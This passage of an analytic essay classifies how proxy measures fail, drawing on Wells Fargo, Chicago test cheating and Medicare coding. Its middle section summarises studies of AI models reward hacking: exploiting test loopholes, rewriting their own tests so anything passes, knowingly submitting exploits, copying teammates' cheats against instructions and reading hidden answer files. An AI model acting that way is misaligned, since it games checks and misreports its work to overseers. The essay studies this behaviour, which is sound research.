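Nor can anyone infer the true rate from the 75%. If 96 of the 100 proxies had stayed at slippage, 3 had gone through the stages and agents had manipulated 1 at once, 75% of the known cases would still have gone through the stages, but the true rate would be 3%. Collecting more scandals would not help, because the missing information is about the proxies that did not cause a scandal.

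The known cases of manipulation may also be unrepresentative. If immediate cheating makes a better story, the public might hear about all 10 immediate cases but only 15 of the 30 gradual ones. The sequence would then appear in 15 of 25 known cases, or 60%.

Published collections have this problem because people compile them to illustrate failure. John and colleagues list about two dozen examples, from monetary policy to addiction. For most, they cite earlier writers who identified a failure, and they identify the rest themselves. Such a list is good evidence that proxy failure occurs in many fields, but it can't show how often proxies fail or the order of the stages.

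Successful manipulation may be missing too. McCoy and Haig note that deceptive animal signals are often hard to detect because selection favours the ones that nobody notices. Most known examples come from small animals that are easy to observe and test. McCoy and Haig list how common deception is in the wild as an open question.

A study could estimate the real rate by sampling measures when organisations adopt them, not when they fail. Researchers might list every performance measure that a group of public agencies introduces in a given year and choose 100 at random. They would record each measure's goal and whether the agents had worked under a similar measure before, and decide in advance what would count as manipulation. They would then check both the goal and the agents' behaviour at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone had complained.

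If the true rate were 30%, a sample of 100 would usually give an estimate within about nine percentage points. Some measures would still be at slippage when the study ended and might be manipulated later, so the researchers should report the rate by a fixed age, such as ten years. They should also keep counting measures that an agency had quietly dropped.

Observations should start before a measure takes effect. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge’* (2026) reports that, a year before the cap on A's begins, some instructors are moving to more concrete ways of assessing performance and others are considering dropping letter grades. Researchers who began a study in autumn 2027 would mistake these changes for normal practice.

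The main obstacle is the cost of measuring the goal, which was very high in the job-training programme. Researchers could save money by measuring the goal for only a random sample of agents under each proxy, as long as the agents did not know in advance who would be sampled.

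## In what order do AI models learn to exploit a flawed reward?

Researchers who train AI models can measure the goal as well as the proxy, starting before the reward takes effect, and then repeat the whole process with one thing changed. Doing this in a school or a government agency is usually too expensive. The order of events they find depends heavily on the set-up. In one recent study, honest mismatch between proxy and goal came before exploitation. In another, the models interfered with the tests from the first step, and in a third, agents cheated without any training.

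### What a training run records

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each adjustment is called a step. The developer is the regulator, the model is the agent, and the score, or reward, is the proxy. For coding tasks, the goal is code that solves the problem, and the score usually comes from automated tests. A model is said to be reward hacking when it earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the tests.

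Researchers can also keep a second, better score that isn't used in training. They can save copies of the model during training and ask each copy the same questions. In the Volkswagen case, nobody can go back and question the engineers as they were in 2006.

Gao and colleagues used such a score in 2022. They did not expect adversarial effects from their own models, but warned that more capable models might not follow the trends they had measured. By 2026, researchers were studying models that exploit the tests they are given.

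### From honest solutions to exploits

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained seven openly available models on programming problems. Their main results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a coding model with 14 billion parameters. Its reward was the share of tests it passed in an incomplete set with three known loopholes. The hidden score was the share it passed in the complete set. The model saw only the problems, and nobody told it about the loopholes.

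The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86. On the complete tests, it peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12. Early in training, most of the successful solutions did well on both sets. Then solutions that did well on the flawed tests but only partly satisfied the complete ones became more common. Hacks became the majority last and made up about 65% of solutions by the end.

This matches the staged claim more closely than most of the human cases do. The solutions in the middle period were just good enough for an incomplete test, which looks like honest slippage. But the categories depend only on scores. A solution counts as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones, so an honest program with a serious bug could count as one.

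Beigi and colleagues therefore also tracked three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether it would pass the flawed tests, and explaining how a wrong solution could pass. They looked for these abilities in the reasoning the model wrote before answering, in its replies to direct questions about a fixed set of solutions, and in its internal activity. Two other AI models scored the written evidence, and human checkers agreed with them on 92% of a sample.

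In the replies to direct questions, the abilities appeared in this order:

- judging correctness, at about step 27
- predicting what the tests would accept, at about step 47
- explaining exploits, at about step 103.

Hacking did not reach a sustained 25% of solutions until about step 164. The model's internal activity showed the same order a few steps earlier than its replies. Its written reasoning was less complete, leaving out about a third of the exploit explanations the model could give when asked directly.

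The first of these abilities doesn't require correct verdicts, because the scoring instructions give high marks for a clear, well-argued verdict on a solution whether or not the verdict is right. At step 27 the model had begun to give clear verdicts, but for a long time afterward it was usually confidently wrong about exploits.

### The same exploit in good faith and in bad

Beigi and colleagues illustrate this with a task that requires sorting a list. At step 20, the model sorts the list. By step 40, it has found a trick that passes the tests without sorting, and its reasoning treats the trick as a correct solution. At step 80, it uses the same trick, but its reasoning now includes doubts about whether the trick counts as a solution. At step 140, it writes that the trick does not solve the problem but will pass the tests, and submits it.

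| Step | What the model submits | What its reasoning indicates | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | An honest solution | It is correct | No |
| 40 | The exploit | It is correct | No |
| 80 | The exploit | It may not count | Unclear |
| 140 | The exploit | It is wrong, but will pass | Yes |

From step 40 onwards, the failure is causal in form and the agent produces it, so a label based on those two facts stays the same. A label that depends on what the model knows changes somewhere between step 40 and step 140, although the model does the same thing throughout. In human cases, a difference in knowledge usually comes with a difference in behaviour. For example, the driver who forgot to ask grumpy customers for ratings and the manager who recruited relatives differed in both what they knew and what they did.

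The example is typical of the wider results. Beigi and colleagues showed successive copies of the model a fixed set of exploits. The model's reasoning defended the exploits as correct in 82% of cases at step 40, 53% at step 80 and 14% at step 200. The share in which it acknowledged they were wrong rose from 11% to 34% and then 74%. The reasoning was uncertain in the remaining cases.

Most of the hacking therefore happened after the model could usually recognise an exploit as wrong. If the figures for step 200 also apply to the exploits that the model wrote itself, then near the end of training

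0.65 × 0.74 = 48%

of all its solutions were exploits that it recognised as wrong, and only 0.65 × 0.14 = 9% were exploits that it took for correct solutions. On that estimate the final mechanism was manipulation, even if the label requires knowledge, while the first exploits were made in good faith.

"Knowledge" here means what the model writes and can explain when asked. A model might recognise an exploit when it assesses one but not use that understanding when it writes code. To test whether models use it, Beigi and colleagues suppressed the internal patterns associated with the three abilities. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, so the understanding seems to have contributed to the hacking. But suppressing it also reduced the partly correct solutions of the middle period, so the line between slippage and exploitation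 may be less sharp inside the model than in the scores.

An agent can also know about a trick without knowing that it defeats the purpose of the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested AI agents on machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts. Two AI judges both classed 681 runs as reward hacking. In 291 of these (43%), the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. Such an agent may have misunderstood the task, or it may have understood the task and made what it did sound better than it was. Only the second would be manipulation, and the agent's own account isn't always enough to tell which happened.

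### What happens when the reward changes

At about step 180, when 40% of the model's solutions were hacks, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of it and continued training each with a different reward, without telling the model about the change.

Three of the copies left only one of the three loopholes open. The model moved to whichever loophole remained, which accounted for 85–91% of its hacks. It became better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more.

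Another copy trained on the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the copy could still explain exploits just as well. After 80 steps the researchers brought back the flawed tests, and the hack rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

If the relapse counts as a new case, it has a different origin label from the first failure. The model, the loopholes and the reward were the same, but this time the model could explain the exploits from the start. The job-training centres that had already learned to use closing dates under an earlier programme were in a similar position.

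The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended with a hack rate of only 8% and developed little of the understanding that came before hacking in the larger model. Understanding did not always lead to hacking. A version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions was the best at explaining exploits, but it hacked less than the other instruction-trained models in the comparison.

### Exploit attempts that came first

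In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found a different order in two smaller models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The models could solve each programming problem or rewrite the function that tested their solution. The researchers allowed the rewriting but never suggested it.

For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but earned little reward, because the new tests contained real checks that their own solutions failed. From about step 10 to step 25 they mostly tried to solve the problems. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, now so that any solution would pass. The pattern appeared in both models and in all five repetitions. By the end of training, Phi hacked 99.9% of the time when it could. Without that option, it solved 1.2% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy that had never had access to the tests.

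Differences in set-up probably explain much of why Wu and Tang's result differs from Beigi and colleagues'. Wu and Tang's models had direct access to the tests from the start, so they could interfere with them without first discovering a subtle loophole. Wu and Tang also made the reward for correctness all or nothing, whereas Beigi and colleagues rewarded each test passed. A half-right solution therefore earned Wu and Tang's models almost nothing, which left much less room for a middle period of partly correct work. The problems were also hard for such small models, so honest attempts rarely earned a reward.

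Wu and Tang tested the last of these explanations. When given easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting tests. Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step. The lower the limit, the shorter the honest period became in both models. This is good evidence that a shortage of reward for honest solutions drives the return to exploitation. These results don't explain why rewriting came first, and nobody seems to have tried giving Beigi and colleagues' model the same access to its tests.

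It is also doubtful that the first rewrites were attempts to cheat, since writing a strict test would not help a model do so. A programmer who is asked for code may well add tests, and a model that has learned from such programmers might do the same without trying to increase its reward. Wu and Tang call these early rewrites failed hacking, but their label depends only on what the model did, regardless of why. When they compared the models' internal activity with patterns for several concepts, hacking matched the pattern for taking a shortcut much more closely than the pattern for deception.

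Whatever the reason for the early rewrites, they raised neither the proxy nor the goal, so no proxy failure had occurred yet. The failure began at about step 25, when rewriting started to raise the proxy. Its mechanism stayed the same from then on, so it gets the same label whether it is classified by how it began or by how it ended.

The honest period in the middle was not slippage, because a solution that passed the original tests served the goal. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern within single sessions, without any training. Agents played ten word-guessing games in a row, remembering the earlier ones, and could find the answers in a hidden file. They often played several games before first opening the file, and after that they almost always opened it again. Two of the five models in the wider study never opened it in this set-up.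 An honest start is much more common in these experiments than honest slippage.

### How much the timing varies

A few runs could give a misleading impression of when exploitation begins. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs with two sizes of model and 33 recipes. A recipe combines a starting model, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate. The paper def
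ines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. The order of the problems and the number of attempts at each one could both greatly affect the timing. Putting easy problems first tended to make the onset earlier, perhaps because correct solutions became scarce later in training, which would fit Wu and Tang's result. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to help choose four orderings, which delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

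Even runs with the same recipe gave different results. For each of eight recipes, Deng and colleagues split ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of hacking in one group to predict the median in the other. The prediction was off by 24% on average, and by 45% for the worst recipe. It was always exact for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, most likely because hacking never became dominant in those runs and the researchers recorded the final step as the onset for all of them.

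Most of the 325 runs used an environment much like Wu and Tang's, in which a model could supply its own tests. Deng and colleagues count a program as a successful hack if it passes the model's tests but fails the full tests. That would include a program with a subtle bug, even if the model had written two sensible tests for it. They also count a correct program as a hack if the tests that come with it are harmful, because this shows "the intent to hack". Because they infer the intent from the act, these runs are poor evidence of when a behaviour became deliberate, though they are excellent evidence of when it spread.

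Twenty of the runs used a second environment, where the prompt showed a few example tests and a program could earn full reward by passing only those. Among the programs that did so, ordinary mistaken solutions were fairly common at first and programs that stored the expected answers were much rarer, but the stored answers eventually took over. Storing the answers works on almost any problem, while a mistaken solution passes by luck on one, so training had more chances to reinforce storing. This is a fairly clear case of honest error giving way to exploitation. However, the prompt also included an instruction to write the most minimal code that would pass the examples, which is close to telling the model to store the answers.

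Some models barely start learning to exploit the reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. GPT-OSS models carried hacking over from one coding problem to another much more readily.

### Learning to cheat from a teammate

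An agent can also pick up an exploit from another agent, without training or earlier slippage. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get past that test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed.

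Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid considers whether agents copy cheats because the record suggests cheating is allowed or because it shows them how to cheat. The evidence supports both explanations. Adding one line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered. But 68% still copied, and those agents could see a working way to pass a test that honest code always failed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record copied it.

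In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how it starts. In one experiment, however, a third of the agents in new teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

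These agents had little reason to think that the cheat served the goal, because their instructions ruled it out. Some cited the earlier acceptance as a reason to copy, which suggests that they treated the rule as negotiable. This is closer to manipulation than the behavior of the model at step 40, which mistook its exploit for a solution.

When a cheat spreads between agents, how to classify the failure depends on whether we are looking at one agent or the whole team. A similar choice arose when Volkswagen took over Audi's idea. For an agent that copies the cheat, the failure is adversarial from its first submission. For the team, the failure began with the first agent to cheat.

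Not every model takes this route. In 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 encountered a cheat that the test accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time.

### Are passive and active hacks stages in time?

Some writers rank kinds of reward hacking in a way that resembles the staged sequence. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, describe an escalation from passive to active forms with four levels:

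1. Feature level: the model exaggerates surface traits that raise its score, such as the length of its answers.
2. Representation level: it takes a shortcut to an answer and makes up plausible reasoning to go with it.
3. Evaluator level: it exploits the weaknesses of whatever judges its work.
4. Environment level: it tampers with the tests, logs or tools that the judgement relies on.

The survey's introduction describes models as moving through the four levels in order over time. The section that defines the levels sorts them by what the model exploits, and says that exploitation escalates as models become more capable. These claims differ, because a more capable model might go straight to the fourth level, and a less capable one might stay at the first however long it trains.

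Wang and colleagues rely partly on a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues as evidence that exploitation escalates during training. Models that had trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This is good evidence that practice with one exploit can make another more likely. But the models met the tasks in order from mild to serious because the experimenters arranged them that way. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that such artificial conditions may not arise naturally, and notes that the tampering occurred in less than 1% of cases in new environments.

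Wu and Tang's models are a counterexample to the idea that the levels are stages in time. They rewrote their tests, a fourth-level act, from the first step. They were small, so their access probably mattered more than their ability. A higher level also doesn't imply more knowledge, since the model in the sorting example was already getting around its tests at step 40 while mistaking the result for a correct answer.

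The levels may still describe a trend across generations of models. In 2022 Gao and colleagues worried about answers that were too long, and by 2026 researchers were recording agents that tamper with tests. But newer models also have far more access to tools and test files, so we can't tell from this history whether the change came from greater ability or greater opportunity.

Other schemes for classifying reward hacking don't place their categories in a time order. *Incident-Arena* (2026) sorts the behaviour of AI agents into attempts, exploits and successful exploits, according to how suspicious it looks and whether it earned the reward. An agent can produce a successful exploit in its first run. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a badly designed reward from an environment with bugs or missing rules, and calls the boundary between them fuzzy.

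A fair test of the survey's sequence would make all four kinds of exploit available from the first step and record when each first appeared. It would need many runs of each recipe, because the onset varied so much across Deng and colleagues' identical runs.

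## Should the label record the origin or the final mechanism?

When a failure's mechanism changes partway through, a single label leaves out either how it began or how it ended. The depot's failure, for example, began as regressional and ended as adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant define the kinds of failure but offer no rule for a case that moves from one to another. The choice depends largely on what the label is for, since preventing the next failure and stopping the present one require different information.

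### The case for recording the origin

An origin label directs attention to the design of the measure, which usually outlasts the people who abuse it. This matters in the case of the American bank Wells Fargo, which chose cross-selling (selling more products to existing customers) as a measure of long-term customer relationships, according to *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020). Its employees ended up opening 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent.

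The bank usually responded by dismissing the employees it caught, about 5,300 of them by September 2016. For years this didn't work. Allegations and dismissals both rose from 2007 to the end of 2013. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a token sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, which suggests many people were getting accounts they did not want.

In Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the bank's independent directors concluded that the sales model was the root cause of the wrongdoing, and that managers had confused effect with cause. Executives had found it convenient to blame individual employees. The model generally called for large yearly increases in sales, and some senior bankers called their subordinates several times a day to check on progress. The bank eventually abolished the sales targets, and in January 2017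 it began rewarding staff for customer service.

The figures partly support the directors. Allegations fell after 2013, and by 2016 customers were putting money into more than 95% of new accounts. But the bank slowed the growth of its targets and stepped up its policing at about the same time, so nobody can tell from these figures which helped more.

Of the four kinds, the origin was probably causal. An employee who talks a customer into a savings account that the customer never uses raises the count without improving the relationship, even if no signature is forged. Classifying the failure as causal would have led the bank to ask whether selling more products really produced better relationships. Classifying it by its final mechanism, as adversarial, leads to the question the bank spent years on, which is which employees are cheating.

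Prevention is also a reason to record the origin. A bank that replaced all its staff but kept the targets would probably have the same trouble again. In the Volkswagen case, the comparable flaw was the test's fixed, published driving schedule, which any manufacturer could exploit.

An origin label also keeps some of the blame on whoever designed the measure. Wells Fargo's board dismissed five senior executives and withheld or recovered more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders. Those penalties would have been harder to justify if the board had traced the failure back only to the employees who opened the accounts.

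However, whoever writes the label can choose which cause to call the origin. Wells Fargo's directors traced the failure mainly to the division below them and to a former chief executive. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that they had largely ignored the board's own central role. An outside investigator would have less reason to stop at a convenient cause, but would still have to stop somewhere, because every cause has an earlier one.

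### Does every failure begin with slippage?

Origin labels may not distinguish one failure from another, because nearly all failures would get the same label. Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional failure "cannot be avoided" when a measure is inexact. Nearly every proxy is inexact, so nearly every failure would begin as a regressional one. The same applies to AI, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, developers always train models on a proxy reward. By this reasoning, even Wu and Tang's models, which rewrote their tests from the first step, began with a regressional failure.

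One reply is that the origin should mean the first mechanism that did enough harm that the regulator would have wanted to act. Under that rule, the labels differ from case to case.

| Case | First mechanism to do material harm | Final mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery depot | Regressional, if one misdirected bonus is material | Adversarial |
| Hanoi's rat bounty | Causal | Adversarial |
| American job-training centres | Adversarial, as far as the records show | Adversarial |
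| Volkswagen's American diesels | Adversarial | Adversarial |
| Simulated laboratories | Regressional | Regressional |

The Volkswagen entry covers only the cars, because the emissions test as a whole has an earlier starting point. Any gap between test and road emissions in an honestly designed car would probably have been small compared with the Volkswagen cars' emissions, which were up to 35 times the limit.

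The reply works, but someone has to set the threshold. Suppose slippage costs a company $10,000 a year from the first year, and manipulation costs it another $100,000 a year from the third. The origin is regressional if losses count as material at $5,000 a year, but adversarial if the threshold is $50,000. If the threshold is very low, nearly every case begins with slippage again, and if it is very high, only the largest mechanism qualifies, so the origin label becomes the same as the final-mechanism label. Anyone who wants to compare cases should therefore fix the threshold before looking at them.

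The rule also requires an estimate of harm in the early years, but usually nobody was measuring the goal then. The job-training programme's records, for example, contain no such estimate.

One could also reply that most failures do begin with slippage, but that the label should include its severity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that slippage is mild when errors are normally distributed but can be severe when they are heavy-tailed. "Regressional with heavy-tailed errors" would therefore be a much more serious warning than "regressional with normal errors".

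This helps only if someone can estimate the tail. A company with decades of sales records might be able to. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can do so for general-purpose AI, because the gap between proxy and goal can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out. For AI, the threshold of material harm is therefore the more promising way to preserve the origin label, especially since researchers can often measure the harm during training.

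### The case for recording the final mechanism

A regulator whose measure is failing needs to know what is making it fail now. In 1996 Chicago's public schools attached consequences to a standardised test. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and pupils in some grades needed a minimum score to move up. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for classes where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where pupils' answers also showed suspicious patterns, such as identical blocks. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. After the reform, cheating rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils.

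Honest and dishonest gains needed different treatment. Jacob and Levitt looked at the tenth of classes with the largest gains. Those with unsuspicious answers had gained 0.59 of a school year more than average, and their pupils did worse than expected by 0.11 the next year. They therefore kept

(0.59 − 0.11) / 0.59 = 81%

of the extra gain. In classes with more suspicious answers, more of the gain disappeared.

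Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, report more direct evidence from a retest in spring 2002. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms where they had identified likely cheating, but held up in classes whose large gains had looked honest. A regulator who treated the whole problem as slippage would have marked down every large gain by the same proportion, penalising good teachers for other people's cheating.

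Recording the final mechanism also loosely fits how courts and auditors treat intent, which seems to matter more for punishment than for deciding whether something has gone wrong. German courts convicted Volkswagen managers of deliberate fraud, but the American definition of a defeat device does not require an intention to cheat. Similarly, auditors of American health insurers check whether a patient's medical record supports each diagnosis the insurer has submitted, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare. The insurer must repay the money for an unsupported diagnosis whether it came from fraud or a clerical slip. Some lawsuits also allege that insurers knew the diagnoses were unsupported.

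Proving knowledge can be very hard. Jacob and Levitt could estimate how many classrooms cheated, but they knew of only two cases in which anyone had disciplined a teacher for it. Such estimates may justify a label for a whole school system but not for any particular teacher. A cautious labeller can write "adversarial" instead of "manipulation", which requires knowledge, but then the forgetful driver gets the same label as the manager who recruited relatives.

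A final-mechanism label can also hide the slippage that remains once the cheats have gone, just as the depot's ratings would still be noisy without the relatives. In Chicago, even the honest classes with large gains lost about a fifth of them the next year. Removing the cheats would barely have changed the city's average either. Jacob and Levitt estimate that the reform raised the share of classes that cheated in any one subject by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If each of those teachers had added two full years to every pupil's score, which is far more than Jacob and Levitt saw, the lower figure would imply a rise in the average of only

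0.005 × 2 = 0.01 of a school year.

Manipulation is the right final-mechanism label for a cheating classroom. But if the city's average score overstated learning by a lot, the main cause must have been something else, perhaps teaching to the test.

Relabeling the failure after dealing with the cheats works if somebody keeps measuring the goal. But a regulator who has announced that the problem was cheating, and has caught the cheats, has an easy excuse to stop measuring it.

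### One overpayment with two causes

The final-mechanism label also depends on when someone examines the failure. Medicare Advantage is a good test because it combines slippage with manipulation and MedPAC has estimated the size of each main part. Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, and more than half of those eligible now get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member, adjusted by a risk score based on factors such as age, sex and recorded diagnoses. The goal is to match payments to members' expected costs, the proxy is the risk score, and the insurers are the agents.

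MedPAC projects that in 2026 the government will pay $76 billion more than the same people would have cost in the traditional programme. In billions of dollars, the parts are

−3 + 57 + 22 = 76.

The first number means that payments would have been slightly below traditional spending without the other two effects.

The $57 billion comes from "favourable selection". People whose scores overstate their costs are more likely to join private plans, perhaps because they are less inclined to see a doctor than others with the same diagnoses. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* describes this as happening without the insurers' intervention. This is close to slippage, except that people choose the plans themselves rather than being picked for their high scores. The insurers may not be entirely innocent, since MedPAC notes that some plans' benefits may be less attractive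 to people whose scores understate their costs.

The other $22 billion comes from "coding intensity", meaning that insurers record more diagnoses than doctors in the traditional programme would for the same people. In MedPAC's example, an insurer would have received $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with diabetes, and another $3,620 if it also recorded vascular disease. Some of the extra diagnoses reflect more thorough records and some are fraudulent, and MedPAC says the available data are often not enough to separate the causes.

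How much coding contributes is disputed. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites a government analysis that puts coding intensity at only 1.5–2%. If that lower figure is right, selection is the largest cause by an even wider margin.

The two causes were much closer a few years ago. In 2023, coding made risk scores about 17% higher than those of comparable people in the traditional programme. Medicare cuts all private plans' scores by 5.9% to compensate, which left them at

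1.17 × (1 − 0.059) = 1.10,

or 10% too high. Selection also added about 10% that year. On these figures someone who applied a final-mechanism label in 2023 would have found a tie, while in 2026 selection adds about 11% and coding about 4%.

The change happened mainly because Medicare phased in a new scoring formula, which drops or limits diagnoses that insurers recorded unusually often. This repair partly worked, so coding's share fell and the label moved towards slippage, the opposite direction from the staged sequence. Adding a date makes the label accurate, but it then describes only one period rather than the whole case.

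### What each remedy leaves unrepaired

When Garrabrant first proposed the four kinds, he suggested a way to reduce each. For regressional failure, the regulator should still choose the highest scorer but expect less than its score indicates. Demski and Garrabrant call this the easiest kind to beat, because a regulator who knows how large the errors tend to be can use Bayesian reasoning to work out the right discount.

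In Medicare's case, a flat discount could remove the whole overpayment on average. The government expects to pay these insurers $615 billion in 2026, so the cut would have to be

76 / 615 = 12%.

After a flat 12% cut, recording the 80-year-old's vascular disease would still bring in 0.88 × $3,620 = $3,186 a year. Insurers would keep most of their motive to add diagnoses, and if they added more, the cut would soon be too small. A flat cut is also unfair. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans that recorded so few diagnoses that even the existing cut penalised those plans, while eight insurers' scores averaged more than 20% above traditional levels.

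For extremal failure, Garrabrant advises choosing options that score well, but not so well that they leave the range in which the regulator learned how the proxy relates to the goal. One version, quantilisation, picks at random from the good options instead of always taking the best. Thomas and Uminsky note that this sacrifices some value and depends on knowing which range is safe. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the danger point in advance, and therefore recommends limiting how hard anyone optimises.

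Medicare could follow this advice by capping how fast members' scores may grow, as it already does when it calculates bonuses for some groups of doctors in the traditional programme. A cap would restrain the most aggressive coders. But it would also underpay insurers for members who suddenly became very ill, and it would do little to reduce selection, which MedPAC finds among people with both low and high scores.

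The check for causal failure is whether raising the proxy also raises the goal, which here means whether an extra diagnosis reflects an extra cost. In a study that MedPAC describes, the risk scores of patients whose doctors joined corporate practices rose by 25% within two years, with no corresponding increase in their use of care. In 2023 Medicare paid about $34 billion for diagnoses whose only source was a health assessment or a search through old medical charts. These diagnoses account for about half of all coding intensity. If Medicare stopped counting them, the other half would remain, as would all of the selection, and Medicare would ignore some illnesses that patients do have.

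Garrabrant offered the least help with adversarial failure. He suggested keeping the measure secret, which is hard when it determines payments worth billions of dollars. He also suggested using a measure so simple that agents can barely influence it, but stressed that this was not a good plan. Jacob and Levitt's suggestion for schools, having outsiders supervise the test, is more practical.

Medicare's guard against dishonest insurers is the audit. Even if audits could remove every dollar of extra coding, the overpayment would still be

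76 − 22 = $54 billion.

Real audits would remove much less, because a well-documented diagnosis passes even if a doctor in the traditional programme would not have recorded it. Audits of 2007 data recovered only $13.7 million from 37 contracts. In September 2025 a federal court struck down a rule that would have let Medicare apply the error rate in a sample to many more of an insurer's members.

None of the four remedies is enough alone, and the order in which Medicare applies them matters. In 2016 MedPAC recommended first removing some sources of extra coding, including diagnoses from health assessments, and then discounting whatever difference remained. If Medicare set the discount before removing those sources, it would be too large afterwards. This plan would still not correct for selection, which needs a separate correction.

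A regulator who doesn't yet know which label applies can start with a second measure. In the earlier example, where the goal and the error each had a variance of 1, a score of 3 implied an expected goal of 1.5. If two measures have independent errors of that size, their average has an error variance of only 0.5, and an average score of 3 implies

3 × 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2.

The second measure therefore reduces slippage. If agents can influence only one of the two, a gap between them may also reveal manipulation. Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining several measures with people's own accounts. In their example, official figures for English emergency departments showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been. Faulty memory may explain some of the difference, but the difference gave officials a good reason to investigate.

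### Which rule suits which purpose

The origin label is better for prevention, as long as it records the first material harm. Someone designing a new sales target learns more from how Wells Fargo's employees could raise the count without helping customers than from how many of them eventually forged accounts. The label "causal" alone does not identify this flaw, so the designer also needs a description of it.

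A label meant to guide repair is more useful if it records the final mechanism and the date. Chicago's schools, for example, needed to know which large gains were false that year, regardless of what had gone wrong first. But a single label is a poor guide when two mechanisms are about equally large, as in Medicare Advantage in 2023. A regulator who addressed only one of them would have left about half of the problem in place.

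Neither rule is a good way to assign blame. Most Chicago teachers apparently did not cheat under the same test, so the design of the measure does not excuse those who did. But at Wells Fargo, punishing only the employees who opened false accounts would have spared the people who set the targets. An origin label is a reason to ask what the designers should have foreseen, and a final-mechanism label is a reason to ask what the agents knew, but assigning blame requires answering those questions with evidence about particular people.

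The origin label is useful for counting cases because it should need revising only if new evidence turns up. But early records are often missing, so a count by origin would either leave out many cases or rely on guesses. Researchers who want to know how mature measures usually fail would do better to record the main mechanism when each measure reaches a fixed age. They need both labels for every case to find out how often slippage turns into manipulation.

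## How can one case carry several labels?

Doctors, software engineers and biologists also classify things that change from one kind to another, and all three groups have ways to keep more than one label for the same case. They built their schemes for other purposes, so each fits proxy failures only in part.

### Death certificates

A doctor who certifies a death writes down a chain of causes. The World Health Organization (WHO) gives an example in its technical note *Medical certification, ICD mortality coding, and reporting mortality associated with COVID-19*. The top line is acute respiratory distress syndrome, which began two days before death. The next line is pneumonia, which began ten days before death and led to the distress syndrome. The lowest line is COVID-19, which led to the pneumonia.

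The lowest line in use holds the underlying cause, which WHO's *Cause of death* defines as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death". For a violent or accidental death, it is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. The underlying cause is therefore an origin label. Coders select one per death, so the totals add up to the number of deaths. Multiple-cause analysis, which openwashdata's *Causes of death* distinguishes from the single underlying cause, also counts the other conditions, such as the pneumonia and the distress syndrome in the example.

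A similar certificate for the delivery depot would read "fake reviews, due to a lucky win". But "due to" is too strong. Pneumonia can cause respiratory distress without anyone's decision, but the depot manager chose to cheat, and might have done so for the same bonus even without having won it before. A death also has a date, and often a doctor saw the patient beforehand, whereas a proxy failure can go on for decades and usually nobody examined it at the start.

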